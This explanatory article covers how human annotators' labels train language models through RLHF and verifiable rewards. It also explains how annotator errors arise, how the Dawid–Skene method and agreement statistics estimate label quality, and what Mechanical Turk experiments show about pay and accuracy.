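# Paying for accurate human labels, and what annotator errors do to trained AI models

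## How human labels enter training and how they go wrong

Data annotation means attaching human judgements to examples so that a computer program can learn from them. For large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, this includes writing sample answers, supplying correct solutions to problems, and choosing the better of two responses. People paid to do this work are called annotators or raters. Many work through data companies, and the developer that trains a model on their labels rarely sees how the annotators produced them.

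Some labels are wrong because the annotator skipped the reading, and higher or better-designed pay may persuade that annotator to read. It may do nothing for an annotator who read carefully but believes something false. When two careful annotators disagree because they want different things from a chatbot, there is no error to fix. Telling these cases apart takes some knowledge of what happens to a label after the annotator submits it.

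### From a preference pair to a chatbot

Developers usually turn people's choices into a chatbot's behaviour through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They fit one model to human judgements, then train the chatbot to give answers that this model scores highly. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, this way with labels from about 40 contractors, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Annotators preferred a small InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger and had not been trained this way.

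The training data consists of preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two responses, one of which an annotator has marked as better. In a made-up example, a user asks whether raw chicken thawed in the refrigerator can be refrozen. Response A is a short yes, with a warning that the texture may suffer. Response B is a firm no, three times as long, with a confident account of how bacteria multiply in thawing meat. Response A is correct, and Response B repeats a common kitchen rule that is stricter than it needs to be.

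Annotation forms differ between projects. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the one that the chipmaker NVIDIA used for a public dataset of just over 40,000 pairs of responses. Annotators graded each pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero for a tie, and explained their choice in a sentence or two. They could search the web but not use an AI model. Three to five people judged each pair independently. NVIDIA averaged the three grades closest to one another, but discarded the pair if those three lay more than two points apart.

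When an annotator chooses between two responses, the record that goes into training can be very short. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) represents it as $(x, y_1, y_2, Z)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, and $Z$ is 1 if the annotator preferred the first response and 0 otherwise. This record doesn't show whether the annotator looked anything up.

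From many such records the developer trains a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number for how much people would like that response. The link between the numbers and the labels is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

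If the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, the formula predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same prediction, because the formula uses only the gap between the scores. A gap of zero predicts an even split, and a gap of 2 in A's favor predicts 88% for A.

Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' labels as probable as possible, and labels that were less probable under the current scores cause larger adjustments. When A is ahead by 1, its predicted probability is 0.73, so a label for A widens the gap in proportion to 0.27 (one minus 0.73), while a label for B narrows it in proportion to 0.73. If A is the better response, a wrong label therefore changes the gap almost three times as much as a correct one. If the model can fit the pair freely, the adjustments balance when the predicted probability of A equals the share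 of annotators who chose A, whether or not they were right.

Voters agree much more on some real pairs than on others. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reprints two comparisons between summaries of online posts, each with 22 votes. In one, two summaries of a question about a road trip drew 11 votes each, so their scores should be equal. In the other, all 22 voters preferred the same summary, and no finite gap between scores can fit that result exactly.

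InstructGPT's contractors ranked between four and nine responses at a time. Ranking nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons, so 15 minutes of careless work could add a cluster of doubtful comparisons to the data.

In the last step, the chatbot writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the chatbot towards whatever scores well, with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier version. Ouyang and colleagues used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and another 31,000 for this last step, for which they collected no human labels. If the reward model learned from the pairs that long, firm and strict answers score well, it will reward such answers on questions that no annotator saw, so a mistake about chicken can lead to mistakes about other things. Some developers leave out the reward model and adjust the chatbot directly on the same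 labelled pairs, a method called direct preference optimization.

### Demonstrations, answer keys and rubrics

Before comparing any responses, InstructGPT's contractors wrote demonstrations, which are complete answers for the model to imitate. This set covered about 13,000 prompts. Errors enter training most directly at this stage, because each demonstration is used without a second response to compare it with. If a contractor believes the kitchen rule and writes it down, the model learns to reproduce it.

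A third route, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), has grown important for mathematics and programming. A model attempts a task, and a program checks the result against an answer key or a test. No one judges the individual attempts, but people usually wrote the key. If the key is wrong, the program will reward the wrong answer every time the model attempts the task and gives that answer.

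Most work has no objective test. A program either runs or it doesn't, but there is no equivalent check for a financial analysis or a piece of advertising copy, as the journalist Josh Dzieza writes in an article translated by 凤凰网 as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). Developers therefore pay professionals to write criteria for judging it. On one project at the data company Mercor, several hundred people wrote questions that a user might ask a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed it.

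Such a list is a rubric, and a model can grade responses against it automatically. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) places the method midway between a plain right-or-wrong signal and a preference ranking. Rubrics also help where an answer key exists, according to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), because checking only the final answer doesn't assess the reasoning behind it. But when an annotator writes a bad criterion, it affects the score of every response to that prompt throughout training, whereas a misjudged pair spoils only one comparison.

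### Who does the work in 2026

Developers still buy human labels. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 mentions workers on data platforms who select preferred responses, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the model's training material.

The workforce is large and varied. Mercor alone pays 30,000 contractors a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that such workers include laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, people with a full-time job and a side gig, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Specialists are the highest paid, including lawyers who earn $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). NVIDIA's dataset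 drew on more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions, and the company required a relevant degree for the science questions and work experience for the code.

Models label data as well, and the same system card lists synthetic data from other models among Anthropic's sources, but there are still reasons to pay people. Wang and colleagues argued in 2025 that a dataset labelled by a model is limited by that model's accuracy. They gave the example of GPT-4, which scored 86% on a test of preference judgements, favoured responses resembling its own, and had terms of use that restricted some commercial uses of its labels. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its score is a poor guide to the models of 2026. Their argument about tasks such as writing stories or giving advice is less dated. Training for these tasks is meant to teach a model what people want, and a label from another model is only a prediction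 of that, which somebody has to compare with people's actual choices. Wang and colleagues also pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI kept hiring specialists although they had the strongest models. This is indirect evidence that human labels are still worth paying for, since these companies had strong reasons to save the money.

### Why an annotator picks the wrong response

A random error is a wrong label that does not depend on the content in any regular way, such as a guess. A systematic error recurs for the same kind of content. In genuine disagreement, careful annotators give different labels because they hold different views, and neither label is an error. The label "B is better" on the chicken question could be an example of any of the three.

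The annotator may have clicked B by chance without reading the responses, and might click A tomorrow. Low effort usually produces random errors like this, but it can also produce systematic ones, as when an annotator saves time by always choosing the longer response. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this preference for length among the common faults of preference data, along with a preference for fluent, confident answers even when they are false.

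A conscientious annotator may also make mistakes after seven hours of work, with no time left to look up facts about food safety. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an annotator who marks "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" as true on one occasion and false on another. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that changes in a rater's state during a session, such as tiredness, push labels in a consistent direction rather than just adding random errors.

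A third annotator is rested and reads every word but has never learned that refreezing is safe, so they will choose B again next week. Chew and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an annotator with medical expertise judges a claim about vitamin D and bone fractures correctly twice, while one without that expertise misjudges it twice. Extra pay might get an annotator to search the web, but it won't give them a medical education.

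Unclear instructions can lead annotators to pick B through no fault of their own. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that when people are told to pick the more "helpful" response, one looks for information, another for emotional support and a third for something to act on. Someone who takes "helpful" to mean "least likely to make anyone ill" will pick B. The interview questions in *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) distinguish errors, which break the guidelines, from cases where the guidelines leave so much open that several labels are correct.

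Shared bias is harder to notice because the annotators agree. If everyone in the pool grew up with the rule against refreezing, all five annotators will choose B, and hiring five more from the same pool will only make the wrong answer look more certain.

Finally, an annotator may know that A is accurate and still prefer B, reasoning that many users will not remember whether the chicken thawed in the refrigerator or on the counter, and that an overly strict rule does less harm than one that people misapply. Another annotator may put accuracy first. Neither has made a mistake unless the developer has told them which consideration takes priority.

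Chew and colleagues express part of this as a sum. The error in a label is

$$\epsilon_{ijt}=\beta_j+\rho_i+\sigma_{ijt}$$

where $\beta_j$ is the difficulty of item $j$, $\rho_i$ the lasting tendency of annotator $i$, and $\sigma_{ijt}$ the passing lapse on occasion $t$. Giving the same person the same item twice exposes the last term, which changes between occasions, and leaves the other two hidden. Nor does repetition reveal a private reading of "helpful": as Ghafouri and colleagues warn, somebody who consistently applies the wrong definition looks perfectly reliable.

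Researchers only partly know how much of the disagreement in real data comes from annotator error and how much from other causes. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. In an earlier OpenAI project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers themselves agreed on the best of four responses only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, even though they understood the task the same way and were trying to be consistent. In *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues sorted disagreements in preference datasets into ten sources and traced most of them to causes other than simple noise, such as underspecified tasks and response style.

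Ghafouri and colleagues add that some annotators have no opinion and answer only because the form requires it. When they removed the least consistent annotators from a dataset about harmful content, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of the prompts. One would expect the problem to be worst for contested content like this, and they accept that people probably do have stable preferences between a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one.

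Developers often handle disagreement between annotators by deleting the examples they disagree on. Wang and colleagues discarded pairs with large disagreements for two quite different reasons: the task was too subjective, or annotators had missed something. They report very high agreement (0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) and credit the filtering for part of it.

### Careful judgement, coin flips and moral hazard

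Liu and colleagues reduce effort to a single number. With probability $\eta$ (the Greek letter eta) the annotator judges a pair carefully, and otherwise flips a coin. If a share $p$ of careful annotators would prefer A, the chance of a label for A is

$$\eta p+\frac{1-\eta}{2}$$

The table shows this calculation for two versions of the chicken question. In one, 90% of careful annotators know that A is right. In the other, most follow the kitchen rule and only 20% choose A.

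| Probability of careful judgement (η) | Labels for A when p = 0.9 | Labels for A when p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 82% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 35% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |

Coin flips pull every pair towards an even split, which shrinks the gap between the scores, but on average they do not turn a majority for A into a majority for B. The last column is a problem for anyone who hopes to fix labels by paying more, because more effort makes the labels worse where careful people are mistaken. On a pair like the road-trip summaries, with $p$ at one half, effort makes no difference to the totals, so we cannot use the labels from that pair to tell who was paying attention.

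The model is deliberately crude. It assumes that each annotator's $\eta$ is the same on every pair, long or short, and it cannot represent an annotator who always picks the longer response. It is useful because it isolates the part of the problem that an employer might be able to influence through pay.

Careless labelling is a case of moral hazard, in which an employer pays for effort it cannot observe. The annotator has to make the effort of reading two long responses closely, but a careless label harms the developer and its users. A label chosen at random looks the same in the record as a carefully considered one. If a chatbot later gives poor advice, its developer cannot tell whose labels caused it, because the labels of many people have been pooled.

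## Estimating each annotator's error rate without an answer key: the Dawid–Skene method

A developer who buys one label per item cannot tell afterwards which annotators were careless. But when several people label the same items, their disagreements give some information about who tends to be wrong, even if nobody knows the right answers.

Doctors who take a history from the same patient often record different things, and usually nobody can establish later which of them was right. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979), the statisticians Dawid and Skene showed how to estimate each doctor's error rate without knowing the right answer. In their example, five anaesthetists read a standard form about each of 45 patients and graded the patient's health before surgery on a four-point scale. Researchers now use the same method on labels from crowd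 workers.

### Confusion matrices

Dawid and Skene gave each annotator a confusion matrix, a table with one row for each true category and one column for each label. Each cell holds the probability that the annotator gives that label to an item of that category, so every row adds up to 100%. They used a matrix because a single error rate does not distinguish a doctor who often diagnoses disease in healthy patients from one who often misses it.

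Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, fitted the method to the judgements of five dentists, who looked for decay in 3,689 teeth using X-rays alone. This is their estimate for the fifth dentist:

| True state of the tooth | Dentist's label: healthy | Dentist's label: decayed |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 69% | 31% |
| Decayed | 9% | 91% |

The other four dentists recognised 90–99% of the healthy teeth but only 41–71% of the decayed ones. For 789 teeth, only the fifth dentist reported decay, and most of those reports were probably false alarms. But when the fifth dentist called a tooth healthy, that was good evidence that it was.

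In symbols, $\theta_{j,k,l}$ is the probability that annotator $j$ gives label $l$ to an item whose true category is $k$, and $\pi_k$ is the share of all items that belong to category $k$. If annotator $j$ gave an item the label $y_j$, the probability that its true category is $k$ is proportional to

$$\pi_k\prod_j\theta_{j,k,y_j}$$

For each category, we multiply how common it is by the probability of each label the item received if the item belongs to that category. Multiplying is correct only if the annotators' errors are independent of one another once we know the true category. The method also assumes that an annotator is equally likely to err on every item in a category, easy or hard.

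The obstacle is that we know neither the true categories nor the error rates. If we had the first, we could count each person's mistakes, and if we had the second, we could weigh the votes. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm gets around this by alternating between the two:

1. Guess the true category of each item, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and count how often each annotator gives each label to each category. This is the maximisation step.
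3. Use those rates in the formula above to recalculate the probability of each category for each item. This is the expectation step.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

### One round by hand

Suppose that Ana, Ben and Chloe each read ten chatbot answers and say whether they contain a factual error.

| Answers | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
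| 4, 5, 6 | no | yes | no | no |
| 7, 8, 9 | no | no | yes | no |
| 10 | no | yes | yes | yes |

The majority marks four answers faulty (1, 2, 3 and 10) and six sound, so the first estimate of the share of faulty answers is 40%. If the majority is right, Ana caught three of the four faulty answers (75%) and passed all six sound ones (100%). Ben caught all four faulty answers (100%) but passed only three of the six sound ones (50%). Chloe's rates are the same as Ben's.

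With these rates we can recalculate answer 10, which Ana passed and the other two flagged:

$$\text{faulty: } 0.4\times0.25\times1\times1=0.10$$

$$\text{sound: } 0.6\times1\times0.5\times0.5=0.15$$

The probability that answer 10 is faulty is 0.10/(0.10 + 0.15), or 40%, so the first round overturns the majority's verdict. The verdicts on the other nine answers do not change. In the next round, answer 10 counts as 0.4 of a faulty answer and 0.6 of a sound one, which improves Ana's record and worsens Ben's and Chloe's. Its probability of being faulty drops to 17%, then to 7%, and keeps falling towards zero.

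Ben and Chloe lose the vote because each flagged three answers that nobody else flagged. Two people who often do this will sometimes flag the same answer by coincidence.

But ten answers cannot justify a probability of zero, since Ana may have missed a real error. Pullin and colleagues warn that the EM algorithm often produces probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, and they prefer a Bayesian version that accounts for uncertainty about the error rates. For one of the 45 surgical patients, the best single set of error rates gave a 98% probability of category 2, while the Bayesian version gave 62%. For 40 of the patients, the choice mattered little because even the Bayesian version left almost no doubt.

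The method needs at least three annotators. When two people answer a yes/no question, there are four possible combinations of answers. Their frequencies must add up to 100%, so the data provide only three independent numbers, too few to estimate the five unknowns: the share of faulty items and two error rates for each person. A third person raises the number of combinations to eight, which provides seven independent numbers for seven unknowns. *Measuring the reliability of clinical data* makes the same point about doctors, using three radiologists as an example.

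A mirror-image solution, in which every "yes" means "no" and every annotator is usually wrong, also fits the data equally well. Starting from the majority vote steers the algorithm towards the solution in which annotators are mostly right. If most of them are actually wrong, the algorithm will reach the wrong answer.

An annotator who flags 90% of answers regardless of content has two identical rows in the confusion matrix, so their labels cancel out of the calculation. Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, point out this advantage over voting, where such labels still count. They tested the method on the meanings of 45 English words in context, with up to 25 crowd workers per sentence. Most of the labels had a high estimated certainty, including those for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly, and the crowd's labels cost less than half as much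 as the conventional approach. However, the method estimates certainty by assuming that annotators' errors are independent, so the estimates are only as reliable as that assumption.

With preference pairs, the biases that the method can reveal depend on how the developer defines the categories. If the categories are "the first response is better" and "the second response is better", the confusion matrix will show when an annotator favours whichever response comes first, but not when an annotator always picks the longer one. The longer response comes first about half the time, so that habit looks like random guessing. To detect it, the developer has to recode the labels as "the longer response is better" and "the shorter response is better".

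### What a majority vote gains, and when it gains nothing

Majority voting is simpler and often good enough. If three annotators are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right whenever all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.8^3+3\times0.8^2\times0.2=0.512+0.384=0.896$$

The majority vote of three annotators who are each 80% accurate is right 89.6% of the time, and that of five is right 94.2% of the time. This is the usual reason for paying several people to label the same item.

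The gain comes entirely from the errors being independent. If all three annotators hold the same false beliefs and make no other mistakes, they mislabel the same items, and the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as each annotator alone.

Real cases probably lie somewhere in between. Suppose a shared false belief makes every annotator wrong on 10% of the items, and independent slips on the rest bring each annotator's overall accuracy down to 80%. The majority of three is then right about 87% of the time, but adding more annotators can't raise that above 90%.

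The Dawid–Skene method cannot correct mistakes that all the annotators share. If three annotators always make the same mistakes, they never disagree, so the method estimates that none of them makes any. Passonneau and Carpenter mention a project in which annotators marked the names in a text and tended to miss the same hard ones, so their agreement overstated their accuracy.

### Agreement and the correction for chance

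Most projects never estimate error rates. They report how often annotators agree, which is easier to calculate and also easier to misread.

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. It can be high by chance when both annotators give most items the same label. Suppose two people check 100 chatbot responses for dangerous advice. Both mark 91 responses as safe and one as dangerous, and each flags four others that the other person marks as safe. They agree on 92% of the responses. But each marked 95 responses as safe, so if they had placed their five flags at random, they would still have agreed about 90.5% of the time ($0.95^2+0.05^2$).

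Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.92-0.905}{1-0.905}\approx0.16$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The value is low here because both people flagged only one of the nine responses that either flagged.

Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement, but it estimates that agreement from everyone's pooled labels, while kappa uses how often each annotator chooses each label. Alpha suits projects with many annotators and missing labels. In this example the two statistics are nearly identical.

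Kappa can also make good annotators look bad. Two annotators who are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, agree on 82% of items. Their kappa is 0.64 if half the items are dangerous, but only about 0.25 if 5% are, because chance agreement is then much higher. Kappas from different datasets are therefore hard to compare unless the labels are about equally common in both.

Neither raw nor chance-corrected agreement measures accuracy. In Passonneau and Carpenter's extreme case, two annotators who give the wrong answer every time have perfect agreement on both measures.

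### How often preference annotators agree

Agreement between annotators was modest in early RLHF work. Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. We would expect about that rate if every comparison had one right answer, errors were independent and each contractor was right about 84% of the time. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites a lower agreement rate of 63% from Anthropic's early work.

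OpenAI had also selected its contractors partly for agreement with its researchers. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), it used a soft cut-off of 75% agreement. Such a test removes careless readers along with careful ones whose taste differs from the researchers', so those who remain are more likely to share the researchers' blind spots.

Later figures vary widely. All the values in the table below are weighted kappas, which penalise large disagreements more than small ones. Zhang and colleagues calculated the first two from all the annotations in two preference datasets, MultiPref and NVIDIA's HelpSteer2. The next two come from the *HelpSteer2* paper (2024) and measure agreement on helpfulness scores for single responses. Wang and colleagues reported the last value in 2025.

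| Dataset | Which annotations | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, preferences | all | 0.268 |
| HelpSteer2, preferences | all | 0.389 |
| HelpSteer2, helpfulness scores | initial | 0.465 |
| HelpSteer2, helpfulness scores | after quality control | 0.706 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | after quality control | 0.890 |

NVIDIA keeps only the three closest of up to five judgements, which automatically raises agreement. If five annotators guessed at random between two options, this rule would produce perfect agreement, because at least three of the guesses would always match. NVIDIA's annotators used finer scales, so the effect on its figures is weaker, and the company also screened and trained people more strictly. Still, 0.89 describes only the labels that were kept, and doesn't measure how often two annotators agreed before the filtering.

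*TaP* (2025) reports that human annotators agreed with one another nearly 80% of the time on 300 preference pairs, while language models that labelled the same pairs agreed more than 90% of the time. The models may have agreed more because they made fewer errors, or only because they had learned the same tendencies from similar training data.

People also don't always agree with their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT themselves, so nobody had to guess what the user wanted. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The rate was 74% where they had first called one response much better, and 59% where they had called it slightly better. With 75 comparisons, the overall rate has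 a margin of error of about ten points either way, but one would expect strong preferences to be more consistent than weak ones. The researchers used only the strong preferences to train and test their reward model.

Ghafouri and colleagues found less stability in PRISM, a public dataset in which people score chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. One annotator gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. More than half the time, the typical annotator's scores for two very similar prompts and responses differed by at least 15 points. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that carelessness can't fully explain the inconsistencies, because they persisted among people who passed attention checks. Many of these people may have had no real opinion about how good a greeting is.

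### When there is no single right label

The main objection to using the Dawid–Skene method on preferences is that a preference pair may have no true label, whereas each of Dawid and Skene's patients had a true state of health. If two annotators like long answers and a third likes short ones, the method will assign the third a high error rate and discount that person's votes on everything else in the dataset, including questions of fact. Minority preferences therefore have even less influence than they would in a simple vote.

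Zhang and colleagues found that annotators disagreed by more than a slight margin about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's. In the samples of these disputes they examined by hand, mistakes in the responses contributed to 14% of the MultiPref disputes and 24% of the HelpSteer2 ones, while response length contributed to 38% and 44%, respectively. Reward models trained on such data still scored one response in a disputed pair above the other by about as much as they did in pairs where everyone agreed.

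One reply is to improve the statistics. Hard items break the assumption that an annotator is equally likely to err on every item in a category, and they also make errors coincide, because everybody stumbles on the same ones. GLAD, a method from 2009, gives each annotator an ability $\alpha$ and each item an ease $\beta$, and sets the probability of a correct label to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha\beta}}$$

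An annotator with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with an ease of 1, but only 55% of the time when the ease is 0.1. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) extends Dawid and Skene's method in a similar way, with estimates of how difficult each item is, how easy it is to guess, and how well it separates good annotators from bad ones. These methods treat annotators more fairly when the work is hard. They still assume that each item has one true label, so they would probably classify a pair on which people's tastes differ as a difficult item.

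Another approach is to measure how much of the error comes from the task rather than the annotator. In *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had two more people with relevant expertise label samples from their tasks without a time limit. Because this removed the usual causes of carelessness, the researchers reasoned that the errors these people still made came mostly from ambiguity in the task. They designed the test to judge AI annotators, but a developer could also use it before blaming paid human annotators for a low score.

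A more direct test, used for the dataset VariErr NLI, is to ask the annotators themselves. Four people labeled 500 pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither, and wrote down a reason for each label. Two months later they judged everyone's labels and reasons, including their own, without knowing whose they were. If someone rejects their own label on second reading, it was probably a slip. If they stand by it while others disagree, it counts as legitimate variation in the dataset.

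Chew and colleagues used these data to test the framework for human labelling that they published in 2026. It drops the assumption that every annotator aims at the same truth. The label that annotator $i$ considers correct for item $j$ is

$$\mu_{ij}=\mu_j+\delta_{ij}$$

where $\mu_j$ is the reading that people share and $\delta_{ij}$ is the annotator's lasting departure from it. Slips and difficulty come on top of this.

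The measured error rate depended heavily on the standard used. In Chew and colleagues' fitted models, an average annotator departed from the group's consensus on about 18% of typical items, but later rejected only about 7% of their own labels. The odds of departing from the consensus were nine times as high for ambiguous items. Part of that effect is circular, because Chew and colleagues had identified the ambiguous items from the labels themselves. Annotators were somewhat less likely to reject their own labels when the item was ambiguous.

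Chew and colleagues also suggest finding out which standard suits a task by looking at who accepts whose labels. If acceptance depends mostly on the item, some items are confusing and it is reasonable to assume a single correct answer, so money is best spent on clearer items and instructions. If it depends mostly on who is judging whom, people are reading the task differently, and a developer should consider keeping the disagreement in the data. For VariErr they favour the second conclusion. The evidence is fairly weak, because there were only four judges and the variation between them (a standard deviation of 1.08) was only slightly larger than that between items (0.97). They also acknowledge that two annotators may accept each other's labels because they share a bad shortcut, or because both have expertise that the others lack.

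Asking annotators to review their own labels works well for catching careless errors. But an annotator who believes the mistaken kitchen rule about chicken will still defend the wrong label two months later, and under the test, it will count as a legitimate point of view. The developer needs someone who knows the answer to check for that kind of mistake.

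## Does higher or accuracy-linked pay buy better labels? Experiments on Mechanical Turk

An obvious response to an annotator who makes many mistakes is to pay more. Researchers have tested this mostly on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where employers, called requesters, post small tasks and workers choose which ones to do. Requesters review the finished work and approve or reject it. Workers earn nothing for rejected work, and each rejection lowers their approval rating, the share of their past work that requesters approved. Many requesters turn away workers with low ratings.

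A requester can therefore encourage care by raising the flat rate for all accepted work, offering a bonus for accurate work, or making workers expect that poor work will be rejected. The effect of a higher flat rate is hard to isolate, because even flat-rate work on Mechanical Turk carries some risk of rejection. *Pay Rates and Subject Performance in Social Science Experiments* points out that workers know this and behave accordingly.

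### Higher flat rates

In a 2009 experiment, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts paid people between 1 and 10 cents to put jumbled traffic-camera images back in order. The camera had taken the images two seconds apart, so the job was difficult when traffic was slow, according to The Penn Gazette's account of a lecture by Watts. Higher pay led people to sort more sets of images, but no more accurately. Better-paid people also thought their work was worth more, so they may not have felt any better paid than the others. Paying for a completed quota instead of each piece produced better work for less money.

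Several other studies also found that higher rates bought more work but not better work. Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, got a different result. They had 1,000 workers proofread an article of 500 to 700 words with 20 planted spelling mistakes. Everyone accepted the task for 50 cents before learning of any further terms, so better terms could not attract better workers. Some were then offered no bonus, some an unconditional extra dollar, and some an extra dollar if they found at least 75% of the typos that other workers found. Half of each group were also guaranteed the 50 cents if they found at least one typo.

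The table compares the average number of typos found with the result for ordinary workers, who had no bonus and no guarantee.

| Extra pay | Ordinary risk of rejection | Acceptance guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 (baseline) | −1.5 |
| $1 for everyone | +1.3 | about 0 |
| $1 for finding 75% | +1.3 | no clear difference from +1.3 |

All three methods worked, but none had a large effect, since 1.3 typos is 6.5% of the 20 in the article. The evidence for each effect is moderate, with p-values between 0.015 and 0.042. The accuracy bonus was better value, costing an average of $0.97 per worker including the basic payment, compared with $1.50 when everyone got the extra dollar.

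Ho and colleagues argue that the unconditional dollar improved work because workers with more to lose take more care to avoid rejection. They suggest that earlier studies missed this effect because the tasks were easy or the instructions made clear what was expected. But the last column of the table doesn't fit this explanation very well. Workers who were guaranteed acceptance had almost nothing to lose, yet those with the extra dollar still found about 1.5 more typos than those without it. Perhaps they didn't fully trust the guarantee, or felt that good pay deserved good work.

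A second experiment ruled out pleasant surprise as the reason better-paid workers did better. Workers looked at 20 pairs of images and said whether each pair was identical. Those who knew from the start that they would get $1.50 did about as well as those who accepted the task for 50 cents and then learned they would get an extra dollar. Both groups did better than workers who got only 50 cents. The better-paid workers may still have worked harder out of a sense of fairness, which doesn't require surprise.

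Van-Gael, Graepel and colleagues at Microsoft Research gave Mechanical Turk workers an IQ questionnaire and found that paying too much or too little hurt performance. A comment from one worker surveyed for *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) may explain why high pay can hurt. The worker said that when a batch of tasks pays extremely well, people rush to finish as many as they can before others take the rest. If so, the problem is first-come, first-served piecework, and a developer could pay well without causing a rush by reserving a fixed number of tasks for each annotator.

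The Microsoft team also found that workers did better when wrong answers could lower their reputation scores, which agrees with the effect of the guarantee in the proofreading experiment. However, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, one of Ho's co-authors, advises requesters in the tutorial *Making Better Use of the Crowd* to reject work only in extreme circumstances, because a rejection can prevent a well-meaning worker from getting future jobs.

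### How large a bonus, and for what

An accuracy bonus has to be large enough for workers to notice. In further proofreading experiments, Ho and colleagues offered bonuses of 5 cents, 50 cents or a dollar on top of the base pay of 50 cents. The 5-cent bonus had no effect. Across the whole range, workers found 1.4 more typos for each extra dollar of bonus, but most of the gain came before the bonus reached a dollar.

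This helps to explain two discouraging earlier results. Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) compared fourteen financial and social incentives on one content-analysis task, in which workers classify what material contains, and found little difference in quality. Their bonuses for good answers were only 3 cents on top of 30 cents of base pay. Of the four schemes that tied pay to performance, only a penalty for disagreeing with other workers clearly changed quality. Paying workers by their agreement with each other has since become a research field of its own. In 2013, Yin, Chen and Sun found that bonuses of 4, 8, 16 and 32 cents all produced about the same quality. But their base pay was 1 cent, so even the smallest bonus was four times as large, and they had no group without a bonus.

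The size of the bonus mattered more than the standard for earning it. Workers who had to find 25% as many typos as others did about as well as those who had to find 75% as many. When the standard was 100%, the improvement was no longer clear, perhaps because some people gave up. Workers who needed to find "at least 5 typos" found 1.9 fewer than those who needed 25% of what others found, although 25% of all 20 typos is also 5. The second group didn't know how many typos there were, so they couldn't tell when they had done enough. This is a reason for developers not to tell annotators exactly how many test items they must get right.

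Economists have also worried that a very small payment might be worse than none, because it turns a favour into a badly paid job. In an experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini, students paid a tiny amount for each correct answer on an IQ test did worse than students paid no bonus. But *Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2016) describes a much larger experiment on Mechanical Turk that did not find this effect. Its 9,861 workers each earned a dollar for pressing the "a" and "b" keys alternately for ten minutes, and scored a point for each alternation. The researchers divided them at random into 18 groups of about 550. One group got no bonus, others got 1 cent or 10 cents per 100 points, and the rest had other motivations, such as comparison with their peers or a donation to charity.

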